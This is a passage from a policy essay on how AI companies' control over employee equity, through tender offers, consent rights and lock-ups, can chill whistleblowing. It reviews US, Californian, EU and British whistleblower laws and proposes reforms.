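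OpenAI's first large test of the new policy was SoftBank's $1.6 billion offer of December 2024. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* that roughly 400 people could sell at $210 a share and that their eligible stock was worth $2 billion. Current employees were each guaranteed the chance to sell the full $10 million, but former employees were guaranteed only $2 million, so the old limit became their minimum.

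How much this priority costs former staff depends on how many people want to sell.

Illustration (invented numbers of sellers). Suppose 140 current and 60 former employees each offer $10 million in shares, $2 billion in all, and the buyer takes $1.6 billion. The current employees sell everything, for $1.4 billion, and the former employees share what is left:

$200 million ÷ 60 = about $3.3 million each.

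If the company cut every order by the same proportion, all 200 people would sell

$10 million × (1.6 ÷ 2) = $8 million each.

The priority costs each former employee about $4.7 million in cash that year, although nobody has looked at what any of them said.

A company can defend giving current employees priority as a way to keep staff. Smalera (2026) argues in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that tender offers have become part of how companies pay and retain people, with the company controlling when they can sell and at what price. But former employees earned their vested shares too. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private stock, told CNBC that such treatment signals to employees that "the second you leave, you're not on our team". The priority can also discourage public criticism of a company, since people who plan to speak out often leave first.

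Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and co-founded Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria for the December sale. If OpenAI could open a tender offer to the leaders of a direct competitor, protecting its secrets had probably never required a separate system for everyone who joined a competitor.

In October 2025 the room for sellers grew much faster than their orders. According to Sharecast News (2025), OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and holders sold $6.6 billion. The company had raised the individual limit from $10 million to $30 million. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* reports that more than 600 people sold and about 75 of them reached the limit. Those 75 would account for

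75 × $30 million = $2.25 billion,

or about a third of the total. Under the new limit, a person with $10 million in eligible shares could sell all of them at once, whether or not she still worked there. For people in that position, the higher limit probably did more for their freedom to speak than any of OpenAI's promises, because they no longer had vested shares for the company to threaten.

A company sued for excluding a critic may answer that the buyer wanted only a limited number of shares. That defense would be hard to make for a round that closed with $3.7 billion, more than a third of its capacity, unused.

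OpenAI's next large sale, of about $7 billion in stock, closed by August 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The Chinese news report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026) says that OpenAI bought the shares itself from current and former employees, whereas it had previously brought in investors. When a company is the buyer, it chooses the budget and the sellers. No outside party is there who might ask why someone was left out, and if there isn't enough money to buy a particular person's shares, that is the result of the company's own decision.

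Anthropic's sale in early 2026 looks similar from the outside. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that the company would let "some current and former staff" sell and had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion to buy their shares. Staff sold less than that, so there was room for more sellers. 金融界 suggests that some staff expected a better price after a public listing. The word "some" leaves open how Anthropic chose who could sell, and a former employee left out of the sale would have needed to know the criteria to tell whether she had been treated fairly. Anthropic has since gone public, so its staff no longer depend on such sales.

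### A sale run by an outside administrator

The rounds since June 2024 suggest that OpenAI has treated former employees better, but it has done so by choice. Independent administration would take the individual decisions away from the company. It could work like this:

1. Six months before a sale, the company sends all current and former holders the criteria. Each must be a fact that the share records can settle, such as how long someone has held the shares. Compliance with company policies does not qualify.
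2. The company gives an outside administrator a list with a number in place of each holder's name, the dates of the grants and the quantity of vested shares. The list does not show why anyone left or what anyone has said. A separate contractor checks identities and sanctions lists.
3. Holders send their orders to the administrator. Until the sale closes, the company and the buyer see only totals.
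4. If there are too many orders, the administrator cuts all of them by the same percentage, which lawyers call a pro rata cut.
5. A person whom the administrator refuses gets a written reason within two business days, naming the criterion she failed.
6. She has five business days to appeal to an arbitrator, who decides within another five. If the case takes longer, the administrator sells her shares with the rest and holds the money until it ends.

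The first refusals could go out by the fifth day of the offer, and the appeals would then end by about the seventeenth, within the 20 business days that a tender offer ordinarily stays open.

In the earlier example, a company accused a researcher of returning a laptop late. Under this arrangement, the accusation could not affect her sale, because the administrator has no record of laptops and no criterion involving them. She would not have to prove that the accusation was a pretext. If the company believed she had stolen secrets, it could still ask a court to freeze her proceeds.

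An administrator who wants to be hired again has a reason to please whoever does the hiring. The banks and software firms that handle tender offers usually work for the company, so naming an outside firm as administrator would change little. Holders, including former employees, could instead elect the administrator from a list drawn up by an arbitration body. The administrator could serve for five years and be removed only if an arbitrator found misconduct. The company could pay the whole fee into a separate account at the start. The expense would be trivial compared with a sale of several billion dollars.

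The main weakness is that the company still writes the criteria. It could set a limit of $1 million for everyone who left before a certain date, and the administrator would apply it. So the contract that appoints the administrator should require the same limit for current and former staff and fix the criteria for several rounds. A company would reasonably want some freedom to adapt to a new buyer, so it could keep control over the size of the sale, with sales reduced pro rata if people offer more shares than the buyer will take.

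Blind administration also fails if someone can recognise the holders. Grant dates and share quantities might be enough to identify a well-known founder or an early researcher. The administrator's staff would need a duty not to discuss individual holders with the company, and the company would need a duty not to ask about them.

### Extending the all-holders rule

US law already prevents most of this selectivity in tender offers at public companies. Under the SEC's all-holders rule, an offer for a class of registered shares must be open to everyone who holds that class. Another rule entitles every seller to the highest price the buyer pays anyone in the offer. If holders tender more shares than the buyer offered to purchase, the buyer must generally accept shares from each of them pro rata. Similar requirements apply when a public company buys back its own shares by tender offer.

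OpenAI has not registered its shares, so its sales fall under Regulation 14E, which does not require a buyer to include everyone. A company with too many shareholders must register even if it never lists, but since 2012 Congress has excluded people who received their shares as pay from the count. This makes it easier for companies to remain unregistered, which leaves the employees who depend most on private tender offers without a rule that requires buyers to include them.

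If Congress extended the rule to private companies, a company could no longer exclude a former employee from an offer, give her a lower selling limit than current staff or put her behind them in line. She would not have to prove why the company treated her differently, which is the hardest part of a claim under the implied covenant of good faith. The SEC might try to make the change itself under its power to prevent fraud in tender offers, but legislation would be safer because a company that openly excludes someone has not necessarily deceived anyone.

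A straightforward extension would also let in investors. OpenAI's investors could not sell in the October 2025 round, according to Clark. Suppose they could have joined the August 2026 sale, and that holders of a tenth of the company had offered their shares. Buyers would have had $7 billion for $85.2 billion of stock, so each holder would have sold only

7 ÷ 85.2 = about 8%

of what she offered. Employees would have come away with much less cash, and companies might have decided that such sales were no longer worth holding. A better rule for private companies would require an offer to include everyone who had received shares of that kind as pay, while letting the company leave out investors.

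Even that narrower rule would need to define a sale broadly. US courts decide whether a series of purchases is a tender offer by looking at several features, such as whether the buyer approached many holders with fixed terms and a deadline. In *Wellman v. Dickinson* (1979), a federal court in New York listed eight of them. A company that negotiated with its favoured employees one at a time could argue that it had made no tender offer. OpenAI's separate deals with competitors' staff show how easily a company can run private purchases alongside a tender offer. The rule should cover every purchase that the company arranges or pays for, and count separate deals within the same year as one sale.

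### If the company holds no sale

Neither an administrator nor an all-holders rule has any effect until the company decides to hold a sale. OpenAI told employees in 2024 that it would try to hold one roughly every year, depending on how the company and the market were doing.

A planned sale can also fall through. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Thrive Capital was in the final stages of leading a purchase of employee shares. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had meant to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower valuation if it did. The sale eventually went ahead. Because a tender offer can collapse for many ordinary reasons, an outsider would find it very hard to show that a company had cancelled one to hurt a critic.

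Few companies would go that far, because cancelling a sale punishes everyone. Javier Avalos, who runs the private markets data firm Caplight, said in Wilson's article that companies whose employees have held vested shares for a while come under "a lot of pressure to provide liquidity". As long as current and former staff must sell together, a former employee benefits from that pressure. She loses that benefit once the company can satisfy current staff with something a rule about share purchases would not cover, such as cash bonuses or loans against their shares.

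Weak demand from investors is a more likely problem. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it expected. If demand is also weak in its next tender offer, holders may want to sell more shares than investors will buy. The priority for current staff made no difference in October 2025, but in that case it would leave former employees waiting for another round, which OpenAI has no duty to hold.

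## Rights to sell without the company's consent

A former employee who could sell her shares without the company's permission would not have to wait for a tender offer. She could do this by requiring the company to buy them, finding her own buyer or selling on a stock market.

### Making the company buy

A put right against the company lets a shareholder require it to buy her shares. Many employees of private US companies have one through an employee stock ownership plan, a retirement plan in which a trust holds the employer's shares for the staff. Congress created this right in section 409(h) of the Internal Revenue Code so that people who retire with shares that have no public market can get cash for them. An AI company could write a similar right into its grant agreements.

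| | Section 409(h) | A version for AI company equity |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who receives shares from the plan, if the shares do not trade readily on a market | Every former employee with vested equity |
| When | At least 60 days after she receives the shares, and at least 60 more in the next plan year | Two 60-day windows a year |
| Price | Fair value, based on an independent appraisal | The same, from an appraiser the company cannot dismiss |
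| Payment | Within 30 days or, if she receives her whole account at once, in instalments over up to five years with interest and security | Within 30 days, for up to 10% of her original holding each year |

The company would have to create this right by contract, because equity grants at AI companies are not part of such retirement plans. Federal law caps plan contributions at roughly $70,000 per person a year, far below the $1.5 million average at OpenAI.

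A contract should not copy the statute's long delay for people who quit before retirement age. The plan can generally wait until the sixth year after they leave to start handing over their shares, and they have no put right until then. A researcher who quit in 2026 might have to wait until the end of 2032.

An appraiser may discount the shares heavily because they are private and hard to sell, and a former employee could then receive much less than sellers in a tender offer. The contract could require the appraiser to start from the last tender price and give written reasons for any departure from it.

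Illustration (invented figures). For the former employee with $2 million in vested shares, a feared 5% chance of losing their whole value put a price of $100,000 on speaking. With the put right, exclusion from every future sale would still leave her with $200,000 a year for ten years, assuming a constant share price. If she discounts future money at 8% a year, those payments are worth about $1.34 million today, and the expected cost falls to

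0.05 × ($2,000,000 − $1,340,000) = $33,000.

### Whether a put right would drain the company

The obvious objection is that the company may need its cash for something else.

Illustration (the 5% is an invented figure). Suppose former staff hold 5% of a company and all of them sell a tenth of their shares in one year. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives a value for OpenAI that would make the bill

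0.05 × $1.25 trillion × 0.10 = $6.25 billion.

Anthropic no longer needs a put right, but its filings make the objection easier to test. The company had about 13.4 billion shares after its listing, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83 they were worth about $1.11 trillion, so the bill would have been

0.05 × $1.11 trillion × 0.10 = about $5.6 billion.

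*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 or so current employees at $232 billion. Under the 5% assumption, former staff hold about a quarter as much.

Anthropic could have afforded a year's purchases, which would have used about 4% of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz says it had. They would also have equalled less than 1% of the $895.4 billion in computing commitments reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reports that the company offered in February to buy up to $6 billion of stock from staff. That was about 1.7% of the company at that valuation, compared with 0.5% a year under the put right. But investors' money would have paid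 for much of the put right, since Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion and it made an operating loss in the third quarter.

OpenAI would find the obligation harder to meet. The $6.25 billion is less than the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent buying back shares by August 2026, but more than half of the $11 billion that Deutscher reported it had raised. OpenAI chose when to make its August purchase, but a put right would require it to pay even in a year when investors were reluctant. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

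The worst case is a sudden fall in value. If an appraiser values the shares in January and bad news halves their worth by June, nearly everyone will want to sell at the January price. The company can avoid this by having the appraiser set the price at the end of each window. It could also cap total purchases at, say, 1% of its value a year and reduce all orders by the same percentage if they exceed the cap. When it is short of cash, it could pay in instalments with interest, as in section 409(h).

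Delaware law also limits put rights, because Section 160 of its corporation law bars a company from buying its own shares if the purchase would impair its capital. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), investors had a contractual right to make a software company redeem their preferred stock for about $67 million. The board redeemed small amounts and said the company lacked the funds to redeem more. The Court of Chancery accepted the board's judgment because the investors had not shown that the board acted in bad faith or used unreliable methods. A put right therefore offers the least protection when a company is in financial trouble, which may also be when employees have the most to warn about.

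### Selling to someone else

In a private sale, a buyer rather than the company pays for the shares. Two kinds of contract term usually restrict these sales, and they have very different effects on a critic of the company.

Under a right of first refusal, a holder who finds a buyer must first offer the shares to the company on the same terms. The company often has about 30 days to match the offer. If it does, a holder who has criticized the company still gets her money. But the right can make buyers harder to find, because an investor may not bother to research and bid for shares that the company can take at the last moment.

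A consent requirement is more dangerous than a right of first refusal because the company can reject a buyer without buying the shares itself. OpenAI has a consent requirement, and Anthropic had one before its listing.

Even without a consent requirement, a holder of unregistered shares needs an exemption from US securities law to resell them, most often the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 144. Someone who is not a company insider can generally use this rule to resell a private company's shares after holding them for a year. For shares bought with options, the year normally starts when the holder pays for them. Most former employees who have held their shares for a long time would qualify.

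The number of shareholders is a bigger problem for the company. Staff who received shares as pay do not count towards the 2,000-holder limit for unregistered companies, but outsiders who buy from them do. If 500 former employees each sold to three different buyers, the company would have 1,500 more holders to count. A single fund that bought from all of them would ordinarily add only one, unless it was set up mainly to evade the limit.

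A company could promise not to refuse consent because of speech, but a holder would then have to prove why it had refused. A short list of permitted reasons would spare her that:

> The Company may refuse a transfer only if it would break the law, force the Company to register its shares, or give shares to a listed competitor or a person under sanctions. The Company must state its reason in writing within fifteen days, or it will be treated as having consented.

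If a critic wants to sell to an ordinary investment fund, any dispute is about the fund, and what she has said in interviews is irrelevant. The company should publish its list of competitors in advance, because otherwise the developer of a general-purpose AI model could call almost any technology investor a competitor.

Courts already review refusals of consent in other fields, such as commercial leasing. In *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a landlord with a general right to refuse consent to a new tenant needed a commercially reasonable objection. Listing the permitted grounds for refusal in the contract would be more predictable than asking a judge to extend that reasoning to shares, especially where the contract otherwise gives the company sole discretion.

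Private buyers would still pay less if they could not see the company's accounts. But a critic who sold $2 million in shares at a 20% discount would receive $1.6 million, which is much better than holding shares that nobody may buy.

### Giving shares to charity

Donations need consent too, because a gift of shares is a transfer. Field reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (November 2025) that the company's equity team had emailed staff about a new opportunity to donate. Former employees could also take part, although OpenAI had earlier expected to exclude them. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025), the announcement came roughly 18 months after OpenAI first told workers that a donation round would follow the SoftBank sale. Some workers' six-figure grants from 2019 could now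 fund donations worth millions.

The delay mattered because selling first and donating the cash can leave much less for the charity.

Illustration (invented figures). An employee's shares cost her nothing, are now worth $1 million, and would be taxed at 35% if she sold them. If she sells and donates what remains, the charity gets

$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.35) = $650,000.

If she donates the shares directly, it gets shares worth the full $1 million, and she may also be able to deduct their value from her taxable income.

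Opening donations to former employees was an improvement, but OpenAI still decided when they could give and which equity was eligible. A company could instead promise to apply the same short list of reasons to gifts, and the promise should also cover the charity's later sale of the shares. Otherwise the company could approve the gift but refuse to let the charity sell, and so keep some influence over a donor who cares about the charity's work.

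### After a stock market listing

Once shares trade on an exchange, a former employee can sell them through a broker, but usually only after the lock-up, a temporary ban on sales by insiders that traditionally lasts about 180 days. The ban is meant to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price.

Anthropic used a series of release dates instead. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares on 18 November, and they began trading the next day. The terms for staff appeared in an amendment to its October filing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former employees and consultants, together with directors and officers who were not founders, could sell some shares from the first trading day. The limit was 10% of the securities that the group held under lock-up. MarketWatch took the following schedule from the final prospectus:

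| Earliest date | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million, for the group that includes former staff |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million Class A and Class N |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million Class A and Class N |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million Class A and Class N |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million Class A and Class N |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

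More releases follow each later earnings report until all the shares are free.

If everyone in the group could sell the same proportion of their shares on the first day, a former employee with 20,000 shares could have sold 2,000, worth $166,000 at the offering price. She would have carried the market risk on the other 18,000, and the stock fell from $111.50 at the open to $88.30 at the next day's close. But the first-day terms treated current and former staff as one group, whereas OpenAI's tender offers put current staff first.

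The banks that run an offering can often release a chosen holder from a lock-up early, and the company may influence whom they choose. To prevent favouritism, the lock-up agreement should require the banks to release the same percentage of every holder's shares whenever they release anyone's.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. More than 900 million of its shares came out of lock-up on 6 August (Towfighi, 2026, *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today*). This more than doubled the number trading publicly, and another 12.9 billion were due to follow by mid-2027 (Reuters, *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*). Former xAI staff who hold SpaceX stock can therefore sell it in stages as the lock-ups end.

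OpenAI remains private. If it listed on 30 June 2027, the end of the expected listing period, and used a traditional 180-day lock-up, former employees might have to wait until 27 December 2027 to sell freely. The company could also postpone the listing again, so the prospect of one does not give staff a right to sell.

Insider-trading law may also bar an engineer who knows about a serious, undisclosed safety failure from selling her shares until the public knows about it too. If she speaks first, the price may fall before she can sell. One answer is a trading plan that sells her shares on a fixed schedule. She must adopt it in good faith while she has no inside information. Reuters reported that Anthropic had considered requiring rank-and-file employees to use such plans. A plan could help a future critic if the company could not cancel it after she spoke.

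### What a listing leaves in place

Losing unvested awards is the largest remaining risk for current employees. Someone one year into a four-year, $4 million grant still has $3 million to earn, and she normally loses it if the company dismisses her. Even if the company is listed on a stock market, she cannot sell shares she has not yet received. Listing therefore helps former employees more than current ones, who may know most about current dangers.

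Former employees can also face administrative delays. Old share certificates or electronic records may carry a notice restricting resale, and the company's agent may refuse to remove it without approval from the company's lawyers. Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model prospectus text, explains that registering shares issued under employee plans on Form S-8 makes them eligible for public sale, subject to any lock-up. For other shares, the Uniform Commercial Code, which Delaware has adopted, makes a company liable for losses if it unreasonably delays a transfer it has a duty to register. A grant agreement could add a five-day deadline for removing the notice.

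Repurchase rights end at listing only if the contract says so. Many companies' rights of first refusal expire then, but a separate clause may let the company buy back vested shares or demand the proceeds of past sales. LKQ was already listed when it demanded eight years of proceeds from Robert Rutledge, the plant manager who joined a competitor. If his agreements had penalised criticism as they penalised joining a competitor, being able to sell his shares on the exchange would not have protected him. A grant agreement should therefore include a covenant that bars the company from reclaiming sale proceeds because of speech and that continues after a listing.

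Exit agreements also remain in force when employees can sell their shares freely. Meta was a public company throughout its dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, and it could still enforce her promise not to disparage it. Even an employee who sells all her shares can remain bound by a promise of silence she made in return for severance.

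## Laws against making pay depend on silence

If a company will not release an employee from a promise of silence, only a law can. Some laws make such promises unenforceable, so a company that sues over a protected report loses. Others forbid companies to ask for one, and a regulator can fine a company for asking even if every employee signs and keeps the promise.

Suppose an engineer must promise not to contact regulators or lose $2 million in vested equity. If the law only makes the promise unenforceable, her best course is to sign, keep the shares and report anyway, but she would have to know that the promise was void and trust a court to agree. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in March 2026 that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that the agreements are unenforceable.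 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite this finding in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* to argue for banning the agreements themselves. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can deter even someone who would probably win.

### The SEC's Rule 21F-17

The best-known American ban of this kind is Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It forbids any action to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, and the SEC does not have to show that anyone kept quiet. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact breaks the rule.

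In several cases the company had made money depend on a promise of silence. NeuStar, a technology company in Virginia, used severance agreements that barred departing employees from disparaging it to the SEC and others. Those who broke the promise could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. At least 246 people signed, and the SEC found that the clause had kept at least one of them from contacting the agency. NeuStar paid a $180,000 penalty in 2016.

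D. E. Shaw's case is the closest to OpenAI's because the hedge fund put pay from earlier years at risk. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, about 400 departing employees had to confirm that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. The firm told staff in a company policy that they could talk to regulators, but it left the release forms unchanged for years. It paid $10 million in September 2023.

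That same month Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that allowed people to file complaints with the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), these rewards are 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. The case matters for AI developers because it confirmed that privately held companies can break the rule.

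J.P. Morgan's brokerage business paid the largest penalty in this group, $18 million, in January 2024. It had asked clients, not employees, to sign confidentiality agreements when it paid them more than $1,000 to settle a complaint. At least 362 clients signed the agreements, which allowed them to answer questions from the SEC but not to contact it themselves.

Dividing each penalty by the number of signatures gives a rough price for each promise:

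- NeuStar: $180,000 ÷ 246 = about $730
- D. E. Shaw: $10 million ÷ 400 = $25,000
- J.P. Morgan: $18 million ÷ 362 = about $50,000

An investigation also costs a company legal fees and bad publicity. Even so, these are modest sums beside the average OpenAI employee's stock pay.

A company can also comply with Rule 21F-17 and keep most of its restrictions on speech if it adds a clear paragraph telling people that they may contact the SEC and collect a reward. OpenAI's 2024 exit release had an exception for government agencies, so its lifelong ban on public criticism would not, by itself, have broken the rule.

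Whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged in a letter, which the Washington Post reported, that the agreements made staff waive whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Sen. Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman that year about these allegedly illegal restrictions, according to the senator's office. The allegation about rewards was probably the strongest, since Monolith had paid a penalty for a similar waiver ten months earlier. The complaint has led to no publicly known charge or settlement. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it is unclear whether it cleared OpenAI, dropped the matter or never opened a case.

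The SEC has since become less active in enforcing the rule. Sayidali and colleagues write that it brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, but by March 2026 Debevoise described such cases as de-emphasised. Whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Debevoise still advises companies to check their severance agreements, releases and training materials against the rule, because a future administration may be stricter. But employees depend on the SEC to enforce the rule, and those who receive illegal exit agreements today cannot count on it to act.

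### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers have nothing to do with securities law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill known as S. 1792, would protect reports about three subjects:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
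- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system

The bill covers current and former employees and contractors at companies of any size. They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or people inside the company with the authority to act. The list does not include journalists, independent researchers or campaign groups. A person who turns out to be mistaken is still protected if their belief was reasonable.

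The second subject is the bill's main advance, because an employee could report a danger that no law yet forbids. But the words "appropriately respond" give the company a defence. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that even a cosmetic response might count against her. That slightly overstates her burden, since she would only need to reasonably believe both. Still, a junior engineer may know that a model is dangerous without knowing what senior managers have done about it.

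S. 1792 doesn't mention shares, options or equity. It forbids companies from firing, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise discriminating against someone "in the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment". A former employee excluded from a tender offer would argue that access to the sale is a post-employment condition of her pay. The company would answer that it was dealing with her as an investor. Her argument is stronger if the company has separate rules for former staff, as OpenAI did, because what she can sell then depends on her employment history.

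The bill also helps her because its definition of an employer includes any business that compensates a person for work, and because it forbids indirect as well as direct retaliation. A separate holding company that issues units as pay would have trouble arguing that it was not an employer. But Sayidali and colleagues think a court could rule either way on equity, particularly at a private company whose shares are hard to value.

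The bill forbids retaliation for making a report or assisting an investigation, but not for refusing to sign an exit agreement. If the bill had been law in 2024, Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's exit agreement and still gone to a regulator, because no contract can waive the bill's protections. But if he had refused to sign and OpenAI had cancelled his units, he would have struggled to show that it did so because of a report. The law would in effect have encouraged him to sign, and the agreement would still have stopped him from criticising the company in public.

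The bill overrides nondisclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements only where they would reduce the rights it creates. A contract can therefore still validly restrict what employees tell newspapers, even if its clause about regulators is void. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) describes the override without this limit.

Two details of the bill could defeat an otherwise strong claim. First, the bill protects only a "lawful act", and the main federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials covers reports of suspected violations of law. If an engineer gave officials confidential test results to reveal a dangerous but legal practice, the company could argue that the immunity didn't cover her. Second, an employee would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing. The bill adopts the procedure of an aviation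 whistleblower law that sets a 90-day deadline for such complaints, and a court might apply that deadline even though the bill allows longer periods for lawsuits.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written in favour of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In January 2026 the National Whistleblower Center described the bill as stalled in that committee.

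### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried another route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress reliably passes it. As late as October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with a Senate committee's version.

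The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appears to be the compromise between the two chambers, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. Its titles on procurement and research contain no section on AI whistleblowers, but the amendment could still appear elsewhere in the bill's nine divisions, such as the one on intelligence or the one called "Other Matters".

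Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced the House version of S. 1792 with the Democrat Ted Lieu, has also put whistleblower protections into a much larger proposal. Section 113 of his office's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, covers "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Sayidali and colleagues count the draft as progress "to an extent" but think it shares the other bills' main weaknesses. All three would help people only after they had spoken, and none clearly covers equity.

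The draft would also require licensed outside auditors to examine the largest AI developers twice a year, with access to their records and staff. An engineer could warn these auditors, but S. 1792 would not clearly protect the engineer for doing so, because an auditor is neither a regulator nor the employee's manager. If Congress adopted both measures, it would need to add auditors to S. 1792's list of people who can receive protected warnings.

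### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. They may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents certain employees from reporting certain dangers. Adopting such a contract or policy is enough to break the law, as it is under Rule 21F-17.

But the ban covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the definition of these employees does not mention contractors or former staff. The danger they report must result from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They may also report breaches of the act itself, such as a false statement about the company's published safety framework.

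SB 53 stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from speaking to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The statute does not list the press, so Bloomberg Government overstates the law when it says that companies cannot use these agreements to bar employees from speaking publicly.

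### Proposals to ban the gag and name the equity

The July 2026 proposals by Gitau and colleagues came from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They would add a version of Rule 21F-17 to S. 1792. An employer could not "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity. The ban would cover imposing or keeping any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that someone could reasonably understand as restricting that activity.

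This would help an employee who receives exit papers, because she could complain about the papers before reporting anything else. It would also cover a threat to her shares, because such a threat discourages reports. But as with the SEC's rule, a company could add a clear exception for reports to regulators and keep the rest of the gag.

The ban would need a penalty and someone to enforce it. Gitau and colleagues also propose that the Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be

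0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million,

or almost three times J.P. Morgan's penalty, for a single violation. As drafted, though, the fine applies only to violations of the bill's subsection on retaliation. Congress would have to put the new ban in that subsection or extend the fine to cover it.

Another proposal would presume retaliation if a company acted against someone within 90 days of her report. This would help a person who lost her job soon after speaking. It would help a shareholder less, because OpenAI has aimed to hold about one tender offer a year. The company could exclude her from a sale eight months after her report without triggering the presumption.

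In August, Sayidali and colleagues called for one sentence that would make equity clawbacks an express form of unlawful retaliation. It would remove most of the doubt about cancellation. But "clawback" usually means taking back something a person already has, and a company that excludes a critic from a sale takes nothing back. Their own article identifies control over tender offers as a main source of the companies' power, so the sentence should cover that too. It could read:

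> Retaliation includes cancelling, repurchasing or reducing a person's equity, refusing to let them transfer it, and excluding them from a sale or offering them worse terms, because they made a protected report or refused to promise silence.

The last few words would protect the next person in Kokotajlo's position, but they don't settle whether that person could also recover the value of lost equity as back pay or damages.

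### Going public in Europe and Britain

Gitau and colleagues would also protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed that using them would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious. Disclosures of classified information would not be protected.

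European law already has similar conditions. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive lets a person go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem. The directive voids waivers of these rights and requires member states to penalise companies that hinder reports, so it combines the two approaches. It also covers former workers and shareholders, and a former employee with vested shares may qualify as both.

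The directive's main limit is that the report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the act's own rules from August 2026. Because the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, an employee can often describe a danger as a breach. The directive is presumably why OpenAI's whistleblowing policy covers former employees and the media only in its European appendix.

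Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect a worker who reports a danger to someone's health or safety even if no law has been broken. But it sets stricter conditions for telling a journalist. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also normally have raised the matter before or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, though this may not be required if the matter is exceptionally serious. The act voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure but does not fine companies for including them.

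British law also forbids employers from harming a worker by a "deliberate failure to act". Leaving her off a list of sellers fits that description well. However, a researcher who lives and works in California would ordinarily have no claim under either system.

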